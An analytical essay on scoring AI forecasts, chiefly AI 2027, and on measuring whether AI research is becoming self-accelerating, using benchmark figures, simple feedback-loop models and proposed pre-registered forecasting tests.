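Figures and dates make a forecast easier to score. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI automates all coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that specific ones are valuable because they give people a definite hypothesis. The chance that every detail is right falls quickly as details are added. With ten independent details, each 80 percent likely, it is about 11 percent.

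In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the speed of real progress with the speed in the AI 2027 scenario, rather than judging whether the whole scenario was right. A score of 1 means that a quantity is changing as fast as they predicted, and 0.5 means half as fast.

| Prediction for 2025 | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
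| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| First AI company valued at $500 billion | June | October |
| Lead of the top US company over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Lifland and Kokotajlo concluded that progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted speed. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, so they averaged within categories first and then across them. The result depends on this weighting, since a simple average of all 15 gives 75 percent and the median is 84 percent. Their choice is sensible, but a forecaster who records the weighting along with the predictions can't adjust it after seeing the results.

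At 65 percent of the scenario's speed, progress from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expect computing power and staff to grow more slowly, so their adjusted estimate is mid-2028 to mid-2030.

This calculation assumes that the scenario can be wrong only about how fast events happen. The method includes a check on whether events are "veering off in a different direction entirely", but no rule for deciding when that has happened. Without one, forecasters can respond to almost any slow year by moving the dates, and never have to drop the scenario.

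The prediction most relevant to a takeoff, how much AI will speed up AI research, is the hardest to check. *AI 2027* predicts that AI will make research on AI software 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, later said that its estimate for early 2025 was too high because it had not yet known about a randomized trial by METR, an organization that tests AI models. In that trial, experienced programmers worked more slowly when they could use AI tools. Anthropic staff have reported that AI doubles their coding speed, but coding is only part of research, and METR's trial suggests that people judge such speedups badly.

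Some of the scenario's claims can't be graded yet. One is that a model "was aligned", meaning that it had the goals its developers intended. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* observed that nobody can grade this claim until something goes badly wrong.

### Measuring the feedback

A better test would measure whether AI research is starting to feed on itself. Cunningham and colleagues define *self-sustaining acceleration* as AI progress that keeps speeding up even if nobody adds researchers, chips or other outside inputs. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Their rough calculation runs as follows:

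1. Training methods become about three times as efficient each year, while the effort put into research also triples. Dividing the growth rates gives a return to research of ln 3/ln 3, or 1.
2. In past data, multiplying the computation used in training by *e*, about 2.7, adds about 6.5 points to the ECI. They assume that an equal gain in efficiency adds as much.
3. Let *x* be the proportional increase in research effort that one more ECI point brings. The strength of the whole loop is 1 × 6.5 × *x*.
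4. Progress sustains its own acceleration if this product is above 1, so *x* must be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15.

A model that scores one point higher must therefore make research about 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model of 2026, scores 16 points more than the company's best coding model of February 2025, which gave programmers little clear benefit. Anthropic staff have since reported working about four times as fast with AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent a point, since 1.09¹⁶ is roughly 4. Cunningham and colleagues think even 9 percent is probably too high, and conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough.

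This conclusion depends heavily on how fast training methods improve. Estimates range from 1.5-fold a year for small models, or 2.5-fold for the largest, to tenfold, and higher estimates give a lower threshold. The next table uses their other figures and also includes a twofold speedup, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Gain needed per ECI point | Fourfold speedup (9% a point) | Twofold speedup (4% a point) |
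|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18% | too weak | too weak |
| 3 times | 15% | too weak | too weak |
| 3.5 times | 13% | too weak | too weak |
| 10 times | 7% | strong enough | too weak |

An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If the entire fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the gain would average about 19 percent per point, above even the highest threshold in the table. Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect is growing, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

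Their condition passes one check on known cases. Economists have found that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, each advance makes the next harder to find, so steady progress takes more and more research. The condition correctly implies that these industries would not accelerate on their own. The industries are useful controls, but none of them had a product that could do the research.

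Even real acceleration might stop early. Suppose training requires two processes that cost the same, and AI learns to make one of them almost free. The total cost falls by almost half, and then progress stalls until AI can improve the other process. Acceleration might also be limited to work that is easy to check, such as making code run faster, and have little effect on the rest of the economy.

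Burtsev (2026) independently reached a similar condition in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*. His *reproduction number* corresponds to *k* in Fermi's pile. It equals the boost that an improvement gives to later research, multiplied by the share of that boost that survives testing and reaches the next system, divided by the rate at which progress gets harder.

Suppose a small improvement could make research 4 percent more productive, but only half of that gain survives, and the improvement makes further progress 2.5 percent harder. The reproduction number is then 0.5 × 4/2.5, or 0.8, so the effect fades. If three-quarters of the gain survived, the number would be 1.2 and the effect would grow. A company could cross the threshold of 1 by testing and adopting AI's ideas more efficiently, without a more capable model.

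The growth might be hard to see at first. In Burtsev's model, the rate of amplification is at most the natural logarithm of the reproduction number divided by the time an improvement takes to reach the next system. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a delay of six months, the extra progress would take at least 1.9 years to double. A company below the threshold could progress much faster just by buying more chips. Burtsev concludes that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that AI has crossed the threshold.

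His model also makes Hanson and Yudkowsky's dispute about a local takeoff more measurable. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work, plus 0.4 from what they learn from each other. Neither would accelerate alone, but together they would have a reproduction number of 1.1. That would be closer to Hanson's picture of a whole economy of AIs improving together. Yudkowsky's picture requires one company or system to exceed 1 on its own.

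Nobody outside the companies can calculate these numbers well. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much the companies spend on running AI models for their own research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, but that share may still be small if it started out tiny. The best evidence would come from randomized trials that give research teams different models or amounts of computing. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

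METR's *time horizon* is easier to obtain. It is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. But it measures performance on separate tasks and doesn't show how much faster a whole research program becomes. It also gets harder to measure as models improve, because testers need longer tasks and have to time people doing them.

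The same forecasters can also interpret a time horizon differently depending on which of their models they use. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that the horizon grew 1.04 times as fast in 2025 as one version of their forecast implied, but only 0.66 times as fast as the version they first published, which contained an error. In their older model, a pace like that of *AI 2027* corresponds to a horizon of about three working weeks at the end of 2026, for tasks completed 80 percent of the time. In their newer model, it corresponds to about a year. A horizon of three months at that date would be well ahead of that pace under the older model and well behind it under the newer one.

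### Why a correct trend forecast is not enough

Suppose one forecaster expects AI to improve steadily for decades. Another expects the same progress until 2028, when AI research will cross a threshold and accelerate. If both give a 90 percent chance to a certain benchmark score in 2027, reaching that score leaves the relative odds of their views unchanged, because the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.9, or 1. Both forecasters will have predicted the score well, but their success is not evidence about whether the threshold exists.

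Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that people who expect benchmark scores to rise quickly may still expect human-level AI to arrive late, because they distrust benchmarks as a sign of it. It describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize. A high score in 2027 would fit both their views.

A good record can still be evidence about a forecaster. *Introducing AI 2027* recommends the scenario partly because of a 2021 post in which Kokotajlo predicted the next five years of AI. He was right about much of it, though AI propaganda had less effect than he expected. His record is a reason to trust his judgment about language models and the companies that build them. It is much weaker support for his account of a takeoff, because nothing that happened in those years depended on AI research sustaining its own acceleration.

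For the same reason, slow progress does not rule out a threshold. Lifland and Kokotajlo doubt that anyone will be able to say with high confidence by the end of 2026 whether a takeoff will begin in 2027.

### A test to record now

A useful test needs a concept, a quantity, a date and a result that would count as failure, so its wording matters a great deal. Among the forecasts collected in *2025 in AI predictions*, Aidan McLau put a 60 percent chance on one of OpenAI's "o-series" models solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. These are a short list of famous problems in mathematics, and none of the models solved one that year. Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by then. The evaluation rated this "mostly false" but hard to judge, because AI is far better at some things than at others.

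A forecasting question can be clear without testing a particular concept. In 2025 METR asked forecasters whether the growth rate of *effective compute*, which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20 percent chance, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent forecasting record, gave it 8 percent. The question specifies a quantity and a date, but either AI speeding up its own development or a huge increase in spending could cause the tripling.

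The following tests would separate the main views better. The dates and limits are suggestions.

| Concept | Quantity | Date | Failing result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research will sustain its own acceleration | Gain in research productivity per ECI point, from randomized trials inside a company | End of 2028 | Below the threshold that Cunningham and colleagues' formula gives for that year |
| A takeoff will happen inside one company | The top company's lead over its nearest rival, in ECI points | The first year in which the ECI rises twice as fast as in 2024 to 2026 | No larger than the average lead in 2024 to 2026 |
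| AI will keep improving at its past rate | Yearly rise in the ECI | End of 2028 | Twice the average for 2024 to 2026, without faster growth in computing power |

Whoever records the tests should also specify in advance the version of the index, the data used in the formula and the person who will judge the result. If no company runs the trials, or the ECI doesn't speed up enough by the end of 2030, the test that depends on it is void and is not evidence for any view.

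Each side also has to state a probability. Suppose someone who believes in strong feedback gives a 60 percent chance that the measured gain will reach the threshold by the end of 2028, and a skeptic gives 10 percent. If the gain reaches the threshold by then, the odds shift toward the believer by a factor of 6. If it doesn't, they shift toward the skeptic by a factor of 0.9/0.4, or 2.25. The believer could still be right about a later date, but would have to record a new forecast alongside the failed one.
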